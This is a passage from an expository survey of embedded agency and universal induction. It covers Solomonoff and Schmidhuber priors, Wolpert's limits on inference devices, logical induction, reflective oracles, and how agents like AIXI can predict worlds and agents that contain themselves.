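The first reading fits the fact that the code of a program that relies on the box's answers doesn't show whether the program "believes" the box to be an oracle. If a person's brain is computable and the person becomes convinced that the box is a genuine oracle, the agent can adopt all of that person's predictions. But it can do so without sharing the person's belief. An agent that treats its hypotheses only as maps also doesn't try to say what the laws are, which is what a physicist wants to know.

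The difference affects decisions when an agent cares about things it will never observe. Suppose the aliens offer, for a price, to found a colony beyond all contact. Its life support depends on a box like the sample, which must answer every halting question in turn. In any computable world, the box eventually gets one wrong and the colonists die. An agent that reads its hypotheses as worlds will refuse to pay anything for a colony that lasts forever, however many tests the sample has passed. Someone who gives the aliens' story a 1 per cent chance might pay a good deal. The dominance theorem doesn't help here because the agent will never hear from the colony.

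### Could anyone tell an oracle from an imitation?

An imitation halting oracle might run each program for a fixed number of steps, such as 9^9^9, and answer "runs forever" if the program hasn't stopped by then. A tester can expose it by asking about a program that counts to 9^9^9 + 1 and then stops. Nobody could wait for this program to finish, but we know from its code that it stops, so the imitation's answer is wrong.

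Another kind of imitation answers "stops" only if it finds a proof that the program stops, using a fixed system of axioms and no more than some maximum length. The tester can write a program that lists all the programs with such a proof, then stops if it isn't on the list itself and runs forever if it is. If the axioms prove only truths, this program can't be on the list, so it stops, but the imitation answers "runs forever".

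Both tricks require the tester to guess the limit or the axioms, and an imitation with a higher limit or stronger axioms will pass. A finite set of tests therefore can't prove that a box is an oracle. But finite evidence can't prove any law, and an agent can still become confident of one because rival hypotheses that fit the same evidence generally take more bits to describe.

The same reasoning would work for the box if the oracle were on the agent's list of hypotheses. As the tests get harder, the surviving imitations need longer descriptions, so the oracle's share of the probability would grow. With the universal prior, the probability goes to better and better imitations instead. Favoring imitations may be sensible when aliens are selling the box, since a hidden connection to a powerful computer is a less extravagant explanation than new physics. Assigning the oracle a probability of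 exactly zero is harder to defend, because no evidence could raise it.

### Wider priors

Schmidhuber widens the list by letting programs revise their output. He calls a history describable if some finite program, which may run forever, writes it and changes each bit only finitely many times. The universe with halting noise is describable. Its program initially writes 0 for each noise bit, runs all programs in parallel, and changes the nth noise bit to 1 if the nth program halts.

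He then considers machines that can correct their output only by moving it later in alphabetical order. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine of this type produces a prior that dominates Solomonoff's and gives the halting noise a positive probability. Some sequences also have much shorter programs on such a machine. The first n bits of Chaitin's constant need about n bits of program on an ordinary machine, but only a multiple of log n on this one.

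In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber recommends this prior over Solomonoff's because it is more dominant and, like Solomonoff's, computable in the limit. A value is computable in the limit if a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on it, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter proved that if we admit every probability measure that a program can approximate in this way, none of them dominates all the rest. If programs can revise their output without restriction, it isn't even possible to decide in the limit whether a program's output will settle.

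Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* uses theories instead of programs. He generates sentences of first-order logic at random, with short ones more likely, and discards any that contradict those already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually enters the theory. A theory can describe a device that answers "stops" for exactly those programs that stop, so an agent with this prior could come to believe that the box was an oracle. Demski had said in the 2009 discussion that he wanted a prior to allow this.

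No program can check for certain that a theory is consistent. Demski's approximation generates random theories, searches each for contradictions for a limited time, removes sentences that cause them, and counts how often the sentence of interest ends up in a theory. The time limit rises with every round, so the estimate converges to the right probability.

Learning may also be slower with this prior. Demski conjectures that reaching the same conclusion can take up to a constant multiple of the evidence required with a certain prior over programs. If this prior dominated the one over programs, it would take at most a constant amount more. With a multiple of 3, a conclusion that took 100 bits of evidence with the prior over programs could take 300 with this one.

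First-order logic also can't express that a number is finite. The prior therefore gives some probability to theories in which a program stops, but only after a number of steps greater than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. These theories blur the distinction between programs that stop and programs that run forever, which a halting oracle is supposed to draw. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) constructs priors for higher-order logic, which can express finiteness, but no program can approximate a prior that always handles such cases correctly.

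An agent that is itself a program has a further difficulty with priors over theories. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sound theory that is strong enough to describe computations. The agent can improve its beliefs about what a law implies, but at any given time some of them will be wrong.

An agent could also start with a modest language and extend it whenever it met something it couldn't describe briefly. But it would need a rule for extending the language, and once someone has written down that rule, Dai's argument applies to all the extensions the rule can produce.

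## What can no agent know about a world that contains it, whatever the laws?

A Solomonoff inductor can have the true world on its list of possible worlds only because it is larger than any world it considers. An agent inside the world can't be larger than that world. Soares explains why shortening the list doesn't solve this problem.

He imagines an inductor that considers only programs below a certain length and runs each for at most t steps between one observation and the next. This makes induction computable. If the programs are under 20 bits long, there are up to a million of them, so with t = 1,000 the inductor may need a billion steps for each prediction. A program that simulates a world containing the inductor has to carry out all these steps between observations, but the inductor considers only programs that need at most 1,000. It therefore gives probability zero to its own existence.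 Raising t doesn't help, because the inductor's running time rises with it.

The inductor may still predict well, since a fast program can sometimes produce the same observations as a slow world. But if its hypotheses are claims about what exists, the inductor is certain of something false. Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it can't compute.

### Wolpert's inference devices

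Some limits on what an agent can know apply whatever its size or speed. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives several of them from the fact that anything that observes, predicts or remembers the universe is also part of it.

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws allow. A device's behavior is part of each history, so Wolpert describes an inference device by two functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so the device could be a computer, an astronomer with a telescope, or even a halting oracle.

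Now let Γ be any feature of the universe with at least two possible values. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ, it has a setup x such that

$$Y(u)=\text{yes}\iff\Gamma(u)=\gamma\qquad\text{for every history }u\text{ with }X(u)=x$$

In other words, for each question of the form "does Γ have the value γ?", the device can be set up to guarantee a correct answer.

Every device fails on some question. Let Γ be the opposite of the device's answer, Y. The question "is Γ yes?" then means "is your answer no?" Either answer is wrong, so the device answers incorrectly in every history, whatever its setup.

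The question can also be about something outside the device. For example, a computer in a deterministic universe might have to make a prediction at noon about the state of the universe at one o'clock. Under the laws, each possible noon state in which its display shows "yes" leads to a particular state at one o'clock. The computer must predict whether the actual state at one o'clock will lie outside the set of these later states. Its display shows "yes" exactly when the true answer is no. More computing time doesn't help, nor does loading the correct answer into the computer in advance. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction in a classical universe.

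The device fails only in a narrow sense. An onlooker who reverses the display gets the right answer every time, so the information is available, but the device's own answer is wrong. Wolpert's definition deliberately separates making the information available from answering correctly. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, would be as high for a device that was always wrong as for one that was always right.

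### Two devices and four histories

One device infers another if it infers the other's answer. A device can infer another that does not infer it back, as in a universe with only four histories, simplified from an example of Wolpert's.

| History | Setup of device 1 | Answer of device 1 | Setup of device 2 | Answer of device 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | same | no | left | no |
| b | same | yes | right | yes |
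| c | opposite | no | left | yes |
| d | opposite | yes | right | no |

With the setup "same", device 1 gives the same answer as device 2 in both histories, a and b, so it correctly answers "does device 2 answer yes?" With the setup "opposite", it gives the opposite answer, so it correctly answers "does device 2 answer no?" Device 1 therefore infers device 2.

Device 2 doesn't infer device 1. With the setup "left", its answer agrees with device 1's in history a but not in c, and with "right" it agrees in b but not in d. Device 2's setup still completely determines device 1's answer, which is always no with "left" and yes with "right", so device 2 can bring about an answer that it can't reliably report.

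Wolpert proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, as in the table. If they could, device 1 would have a setup that guaranteed the two answers agreed, and device 2 would have one that guaranteed they differed. Some history contains both of these setups, and in it the answers would have to both agree and differ, which is impossible.

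The condition on the setups is necessary. If both devices share a single switch, with one position that makes their answers agree and another that makes them differ, each infers the other.

Strong inference is more demanding. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if it can force device 2 into any chosen setup while guaranteeing a correct answer to either question about device 2's answer. This resembles the way a universal machine can run any other machine on any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are linked. If they could, device 2 would have a setup that guaranteed that the two devices' answers differed, and device 1 could force device 2 into that setup while guaranteeing that the answers agreed.

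A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert counts a physical device at a later time as a separate device, a copy of the earlier one, so a device could strongly infer all the others only at a single moment. It would also need infinitely many possible setups.

These theorems rule out guarantees but allow good guesses. Wolpert also measures each device's average accuracy over the two questions about the other device's answer, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. If each device has two equally likely setups and the devices' setups are statistically independent, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. For instance, both devices can reach 1/2 by always being right on one question and guessing on the other, which makes each right three times out of four.

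### Learning the laws and measuring the state

None of this prevents an agent from learning the laws. Wolpert shows that for any single feature of the universe, one can define a device that infers it. The proof that every device fails on some question needs a question whose correct answer depends on what the device answers, and the laws normally don't depend on that.

Let U contain the histories of the row of cells under all 256 tables. We can set the program to wait until its sensor reads 110 and then answer yes if the middle cell is 1 at the next step. The answer is correct in every history in which the pattern appears and the program keeps working. The same method works for the other seven entries, so the program can learn the whole table.

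The program needs only eight cells of memory to store the law, but it can't have a different record for every state the whole row might be in at present. Suppose the program occupies 20 cells in a row of 30. Each state of the program is then compatible with 2^10 = 1,024 states of the row.

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Thomas Breuer, 1995) gives an argument that works even in an infinite world, where counting states isn't enough because a part can have as many states as the whole. Any record of the world's state is a state of the observer's memory, which is part of the world. If two states of the world differ only outside the observer, they contain the same record, so the observer can't use it to tell which state is the actual one. Breuer concludes that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result applies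 to classical and quantum systems, and to laws with or without chance.

Wolpert finds a similar limit on what a device can ask about itself. Suppose a device can ask 100 different yes-or-no questions. That gives 200 possible combinations of question and answer, and the device would need a separate question to ask about each one. A finite device therefore can't even pose every question about its own questions and answers.

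### Programs that contain their own description

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can have a complete description of its own code, so self-reference is not itself the obstacle in these results.

The construction uses a program with two parts, A and B. Given any text, B writes an instruction for printing that text, followed by the text itself. A is the instruction for printing the text of B. When the program runs, A prints B's text, and B then writes the instruction for printing that text, which is A, followed by the text itself, which is B. Together these are the full text of the program. The construction still works if we add further steps to B, such as counting the program's length or simulating it. This doesn't violate Breuer's theorem, because the code is fixed and is only part of the program's full state, which changes as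 the program runs.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses the recursion theorem to prove that a universe can simulate itself. His universe consists of a finite environment and a computer whose memory can grow without limit. The proof requires that the universe's evolution be computable and that the computer be able to run any program. The computer simulates a universe if, for any starting state of that universe and any later time, it can be set up to eventually halt with a full description of the universe at that time in its memory. In a self-simulation, the starting state includes the computer and the simulating program loaded on it, so the program needs a description of itself. The recursion theorem provides this description.

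The simulation lags behind the universe it simulates. A finite memory can't hold the current state of the whole universe, because it would have to contain a description of itself and of everything else. The computer can therefore reproduce its own past but can't use this method to predict its whole future. Wolpert doesn't claim that any computer in our universe could do this, and his "universe" may be a simplified description of part of a real one. A row of cells with a fixed length doesn't meet his conditions, because its memory can't keep growing.

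Another recent paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), argues that our universe cannot be a simulation, because a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can capture, so any simulation would leave something out. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidability limits what we can know about a universe but doesn't affect what the universe can do. Ruling out a simulation would require showing that the universe must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and there is no evidence that it does.

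The reply seems right, as the row of cells shows. Matthew Cook proved that an endless row that follows one of the 256 tables can carry out any computation. So no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether a given pattern will ever appear, even though finding a cell's next value takes only one lookup in the table. An agent could be certain of this law and still have no general method for answering such questions about the future.

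### Beliefs about calculations that are too long to run

Many other questions have an answer that a program could find, but not soon enough. Suppose an agent knows the table and the starting row, and wants to know whether a certain cell will be 1 after 10^15 ticks. The answer follows from what the agent knows, but the agent can't run the calculation. This is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because anything that follows from what the agent is certain of must also have probability 1. Logical uncertainty also affects how an agent can test laws, since Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the observations under each law, which the agent may be unable to calculate.

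*Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats such probabilities as prices in a market. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each of a growing number of mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process publishes proofs. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, and each must compute its trades reasonably quickly.

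A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. An outcome is possible if the proofs published so far don't rule it out, so an open bet counts as a possible loss until a proof settles it. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner.

Suppose 90 per cent of the statements in a long list are true, with no pattern that a fast program could find, and the reasoner keeps pricing shares in them at 50 cents. A trader who bought a share, waited for a proof or disproof, and then bought another would make an average profit of 40 cents a share. By staking only a small part of a fixed budget each time, the trader could limit its losses and still grow rich. The reasoner can satisfy the criterion only if its prices approach 90 cents.

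Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It goes through a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined trades can't make a significant profit. The researchers also prove that if a fast program can write out a list of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach $1 as the list goes on, even if each proof takes far longer to find.

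The method can also handle a question much like the one that no inference device can answer correctly. Consider a sentence that amounts to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", with a new version each day. If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. The prices therefore converge to 50 cents.

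A reasoner of this kind can assign a probability to a program's output without running the program, so it can consider worlds as large as the one it is in. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. And because the criterion is for beliefs about mathematics, an agent would still need a prior over physical laws and a way to connect those laws with its observations.

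### The big world hypothesis

According to the big world hypothesis in machine learning, an agent much smaller than its world can't learn a permanent best solution and should keep adapting. Researchers usually test this by artificially limiting the agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent being part of its environment.

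The environment has infinitely many places, of which only finitely many are non-blank at any time. Every place changes by the same local rule, and the system must be able to run any program. Conway's Game of Life is one example. The agent is an automaton with input, output and internal cells. One function determines its output from its input and internal state, and another updates the internal state.

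Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent in a partially observed world if the input cells include everything outside the internal region that can affect that region over a given number of ticks. The local physics provides a Cartesian boundary, but anything that crosses it and could disturb the agent's interior counts as an observation. Because the internal region is finite, the automaton also can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs.

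They then propose a measure of how well an agent can keep adapting, which they call interactivity:

$$I=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

"Future" means the agent's inputs and outputs over some number of coming steps, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces them, with or without access to the past. A future of 1,000 zeros has almost no interactivity because a short program can produce it even without the past. A future of 1,000 random bits unrelated to the past also has almost none, because knowing the past doesn't shorten the program. But if the agent replays 1,000 random bits from its past, its interactivity is nearly 1,000.

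The agent has to store the bits to replay them, which shows why its capacity matters. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity. But a tape loop of random bits would also score highly without learning anything, so it is doubtful that interactivity measures the ability to adapt. Lewandowski and colleagues call the connection between the two speculative.

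No program can compute K in general, so in practice they compare the prediction errors of two predictors, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning. The score is how much learning reduces the errors. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this score will score lower than it could have if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning is the same as the frozen one and scores zero. The result doesn't imply that an agent must keep learning the laws forever. The program in the row of cells has nothing more to learn about its table once it has seen all eight patterns, although it still has to keep track of what the cells are doing.

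In the experiments, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximise its score. When a deep network with only linear layers chose the actions, the agent maintained its score by producing a gradually changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow this wave only briefly, but one that kept learning could continue to follow it. With a common type of nonlinear network, the score collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network deeper improved its score a great deal, while making it wider helped only slightly. The experiments tested how well networks adapt to changes they cause themselves, and included no outside world with laws to discover.

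## Can a universal learner include itself among the things it predicts?

Unlimited time and memory would remove the limits that come from size, but a learner's hypotheses could still leave out the learner itself. AIXI, for example, considers every program that turns actions into observations, but none of these programs describes a world that contains an AIXI.

### Why AIXI isn't on its own list

The simplest case is a learner that only predicts. If it learns the output of every program, it can't be a program itself. Suppose a program could compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor. A second program could then always output the bit with the lower predicted probability, as Dai's opponent did with a halting oracle. This second program would be on the predictor's list, so the predictor would have to learn its behaviour, but it couldn't, because the program would always output the bit forecast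 as less likely.

Solomonoff's mixture is, in one limited sense, among the hypotheses it combines. A program can approximate from below the probability that the mixture gives to any sequence, which is all that a hypothesis must allow. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and as both estimates rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a halting oracle would only move the problem up a level, because hypotheses could then use the oracle too.

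AIXI also has to plan, which makes it even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI with an unlimited horizon isn't computable in the limit, at least for some universal machines. One cause is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a finite calculation may not reveal the tie. Another is that the usual definition of an action's value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter deal with the first by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and with the second by defining value differently. The resulting agent is computable in the limit but still not computable, so no program on its list can reproduce its actions.

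### The grain of truth problem

Two learners in the same world each have to predict something that is predicting them. Game theorists had already studied this problem in repeated games. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player makes the best reply to their own beliefs, and those beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They called the condition on beliefs a grain of truth, and it is the same as realizability applied to the other players.

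The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that lets players form beliefs about one another's strategies and respond optimally without leaving the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states two requirements. First, a player's beliefs must not give probability zero to anything that can happen, whichever strategies from the class the others use. Second, at least one best strategy under those beliefs must also belong to the class.

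A small class can meet both requirements. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until some set round, or forever, but switches to permanent defection as soon as the other player defects. After any defection, the best reply is to defect forever. If no one has defected yet, a player who is nearly sure that the other will start defecting in round 5 does best to start in round 4, and the class contains both of these replies.

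Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this property is lost when the class also includes tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose a patient player thinks the other will probably start defecting in round 5 but may be playing tit for tat. The best plan may be to defect in round 4 and then cooperate in round 5 to see whether the other player responds, but no strategy in the class does this.

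Adding strategies to a class tends to make the best replies more complicated than any strategy in it. The class of *all* strategies contains every reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive weight. Until 2016, researchers knew only toy classes with a grain of truth.

### Reflective oracles

A way out came from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*. They describe a device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins, and it may put questions to the same device. If M is certain to stop with an output of 0 or 1, the rule for the answers is

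$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{yes},\qquad P(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{no}$$

If the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed and the oracle may choose at random, with a fresh draw each time.

This matters when a machine queries its own behavior and then does the opposite. Suppose M queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer is yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

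- If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then q would be 1 and M would never output 1.
- If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then q would be 0 and M would always output 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q = 1/2. At that value the oracle may randomise, so it can answer yes half the time, and M then outputs 1 half the time. The value 1/2 is the threshold in M's query. If the threshold were 0.9 instead, M would have to output 1 with probability 0.9, and the oracle would answer yes with probability 0.1.

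It is less obvious that consistent answers exist for all machines at once, but Fallenstein and colleagues prove it with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. They consider lists that give the probability of a yes for every question and the probability of outputting 1 for every machine. For each list, they define a set of corrected lists. They correct a machine's probability by carrying its computation forward one step and reading off the listed probability for the state it reaches. They correct an answer by applying the rule above, with a free choice where a machine's probability equals p. Kakutani's theorem says that, under certain conditions, some list belongs to its own set of corrected lists. That list describes a reflective oracle.

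For the machine that does the opposite, the corrected value is 1 if q is below 1/2, 0 if q is above 1/2, and anything from 0 to 1 if q is exactly 1/2. A graph of the corrected value against q therefore has a vertical segment at q = 1/2. This segment crosses the diagonal, where the corrected value equals q, at a height of 1/2. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the segment would be missing and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

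Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions. The agent has a program for what the world would do after each one. Let u₀ and u₁ be the actions' expected values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if yes and action 0 if no. If the values are 0.8 for action 0 and 0.6 for action 1, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the agent takes action 0. Because the agent uses the oracle instead of simulating the world, it avoids an infinite loop when the world contains another agent like it.

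In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that predicted each other with certainty, one of them would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each shows heads half the time. Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

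The rule doesn't always determine the oracle's answers, because a game can have several equilibria. For example, a machine might ask the oracle whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 1 if and only if the answer is yes. The rule allows the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin. Similarly, if two drivers must choose the same side of the road, they can coordinate because they share an oracle that has already made an arbitrary choice of side.

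### A learner on its own list

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then has a cut-off somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and answers yes for every p below it and no for every p above it. A program can locate the cut-off to within 0.001 in ten questions, without running the machine, by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on.

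If we treat the cut-off as the machine's probability of outputting 1, the shortfall that made Solomonoff's mixture a semimeasure disappears. We can then build a predictor that dominates every machine with access to the oracle and is itself such a machine. Reflective AIXI extends this to actions. It maximises expected reward over all environments that machines with the oracle can compute, including environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. Exact ties between actions helped make AIXI so hard to compute, but they aren't a problem here because the oracle may answer at random when two actions are equally good.

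The 2015 proof doesn't show how to construct a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues give a program whose estimates converge to such an oracle. At stage k, it considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^−k. It checks whether a table is consistent so far by running each machine for k steps and ignoring any output that would take longer or depend on a later question. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can search them as a tree, backtracking whenever a branch fails. At least one branch never fails, because a reflective oracle exists.

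This oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the oracle's answer about the machine itself and then do the opposite. The machine's output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty too, and its answer would be wrong. An agent with this oracle therefore still has no hypothesis under which Dai's black box is a halting oracle.

Kusum shows that a predictor on its own list can learn laws that govern only part of what it sees. The program in the row of cells is in this situation, because its readings and the table determine only the middle cell's next value. The outer two also depend on cells out of view, which might follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail at such tasks. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence by using the ordinary predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits and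 making each even bit repeat the bit before it. The predictor never becomes reliably confident of the even bits.

Kusum's proof uses a hypothesis that follows the partial law where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes those forecasts computable, so this hypothesis is on the list and dominance applies to it. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast at step t and the range of probabilities that the law allows. Then

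$$2\,E\Big[\sum_t d_t^{\,2}\Big]\ \le\ (K+C)\ln 2$$

where K is the length of the shortest program for the law and C is a constant. If K + C were 100 bits, the forecast would be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence. For laws without chance, the oracle isn't essential, because Solomonoff's predictor also succeeds once one rescales its two forecasts to add up to 1. Whether it succeeds for partial laws that involve chance is an open question.

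### Worlds with several learners

In 2016, Leike and colleagues found the first large class of strategies with a grain of truth. It contains every computable strategy and the best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the class. But Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers on the 2016 paper, say that paper didn't correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own paper does so for players who know the rules of a repeated game. These players come close to a Nash equilibrium, and they end up randomising where the equilibrium requires it, even though Bayesian reasoning doesn't prescribe randomising.

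A player who doesn't know the rules is closer to an agent that doesn't know the laws of its world. Such a player may never learn the rules, because it may never try actions that look dangerous under its prior. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. They prove that players using certain strategies of this kind, which are computable in the limit, approach a Nash equilibrium in every computable game.

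Approaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two such agents may never learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Whether they cooperate depends on their priors and on chance.

### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats its own next action as a free choice. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about how it tends to act. It takes the action that would be best if it then acted as it predicts it will, instead of searching through all future plans.

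Suppose one door leads to 6 points, and another leads to a room where a correct choice earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. AIXI works out the correct choice in advance and takes the second door. If Self-AIXI expects to choose correctly only half the time, it expects 5 points from the second door and takes the first. Once it has learned from its behaviour elsewhere that it chooses correctly nine times in ten, it expects 9 points from the second door and takes that one. The agent can trust these predictions in the long run only if its actual policy is among those it considers. This is another grain of truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent that meets the condition.

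*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sets of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a universe, meaning a law that generates the agent's actions and observations together. (Joint AIXI also predicts both together, but from the ordinary universal prior.) The agent has a Solomonoff prior over the universes that machines with a reflective oracle can compute, which gives shorter programs more weight. If the true universe is among these, the agent's predictions converge to the correct probabilities, even when the universe keeps changing because other agents in it are learning.

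With this prior, what an agent learns about itself is evidence about other agents. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. If a second agent's program were chosen independently, the chance that it was the same would be about 2^−1,000. But a program for a universe can include an instruction to run the same agent twice. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the prior probability that the second agent is a copy is about 1 in 1,000. If an unrelated agent would match the first agent's choices half the time, the copy hypothesis reaches about even odds after ten matching choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

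This changes how an agent should play the prisoner's dilemma if it treats its own choice as evidence. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. With the points given earlier, the expected scores are

$$\text{cooperate: }3r,\qquad \text{defect: }r+5(1-r)=5-4r$$

Cooperation is better when r is above 5/7. Between exact copies r is 1, and cooperation earns 3 points while defection earns 1. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, which the 2015 agents use, an agent considers only what its action causes. Its choice doesn't affect the other player's, and defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so it defects. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and the convergence of the agent's predictions doesn't settle the question.

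Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for evidential agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the true similarities. The researchers prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. This result is limited because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong. For example, two copies of an agent may defect forever if each expects cooperation to be met with defection, since neither ever cooperates and sees what happens.

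The convergence theorem requires only a grain of truth, which a small class of universes can have without an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues need the reflective oracle to get a grain of truth for a class that includes every computable universe.

### The price of an oracle

Reflective oracles remove the contradiction in self-prediction, but they don't help the learner fit inside a finite world. No program can compute a reflective oracle, so a world can contain reflective AIXI only if its laws use one. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this and imagine their agent inside a cellular automaton whose rules refer to the oracle. None of the 256 tables for the row of cells does so. If our own laws are computable, our world can't contain reflective AIXI, even though those laws are on its list.

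A real program could run the search for an oracle for a limited time and use the answers found so far, without knowing whether they would later change. Such a program is a computable agent, so an ideal reflective learner could learn to predict it. The theorems don't show that two such programs could learn to predict each other.

The 2015 agent must also be given a program that specifies what would happen if it took each action. In the row of cells, someone would have to decide which cells count as the action and what else would change if those cells did. This brings back part of the Cartesian boundary. Agents that predict their own actions don't need this program, but they still need a fixed division of their history into actions and observations.

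Fallenstein and colleagues defend the idealisation as a way to separate problems caused by limited computing power from those caused by the lack of a clean boundary between an agent and its world. It has done this for self-reference, which is no obstacle for a learner with the right kind of oracle. The results give little guidance on how well a learner smaller than its world could handle self-reference.

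### How small can a model of oneself be?

A model that includes the agent can be much smaller than a model of the environment alone. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares the smallest exact models of each kind by their number of states. Two histories lead to the same state if they give the same predictions.

In their example, the environment is a single hidden bit. One action resets it by tossing a fair coin, another leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. The agent is a simple controller that resets the bit, leaves it alone for one or two steps, and then starts again.

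| Model | What it predicts | States |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | readings after any possible actions | infinitely many |
| Agent | actions after any possible readings | 3 |
| Joint | the actions and readings that actually occur | 5 |
| Restricted environment | readings after actions the controller might take | 6 |

The environment model has to cover arbitrarily long series of holds. If a reading is wrong one time in ten, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9 after one reading of 1, 0.988 after two and 0.9986 after three. Each value leads to a different forecast and so needs its own state. The joint model needs only one state before a reset, two before the first hold and two before the second. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one state more than the joint model. The extra state is for actions that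 the controller never takes.

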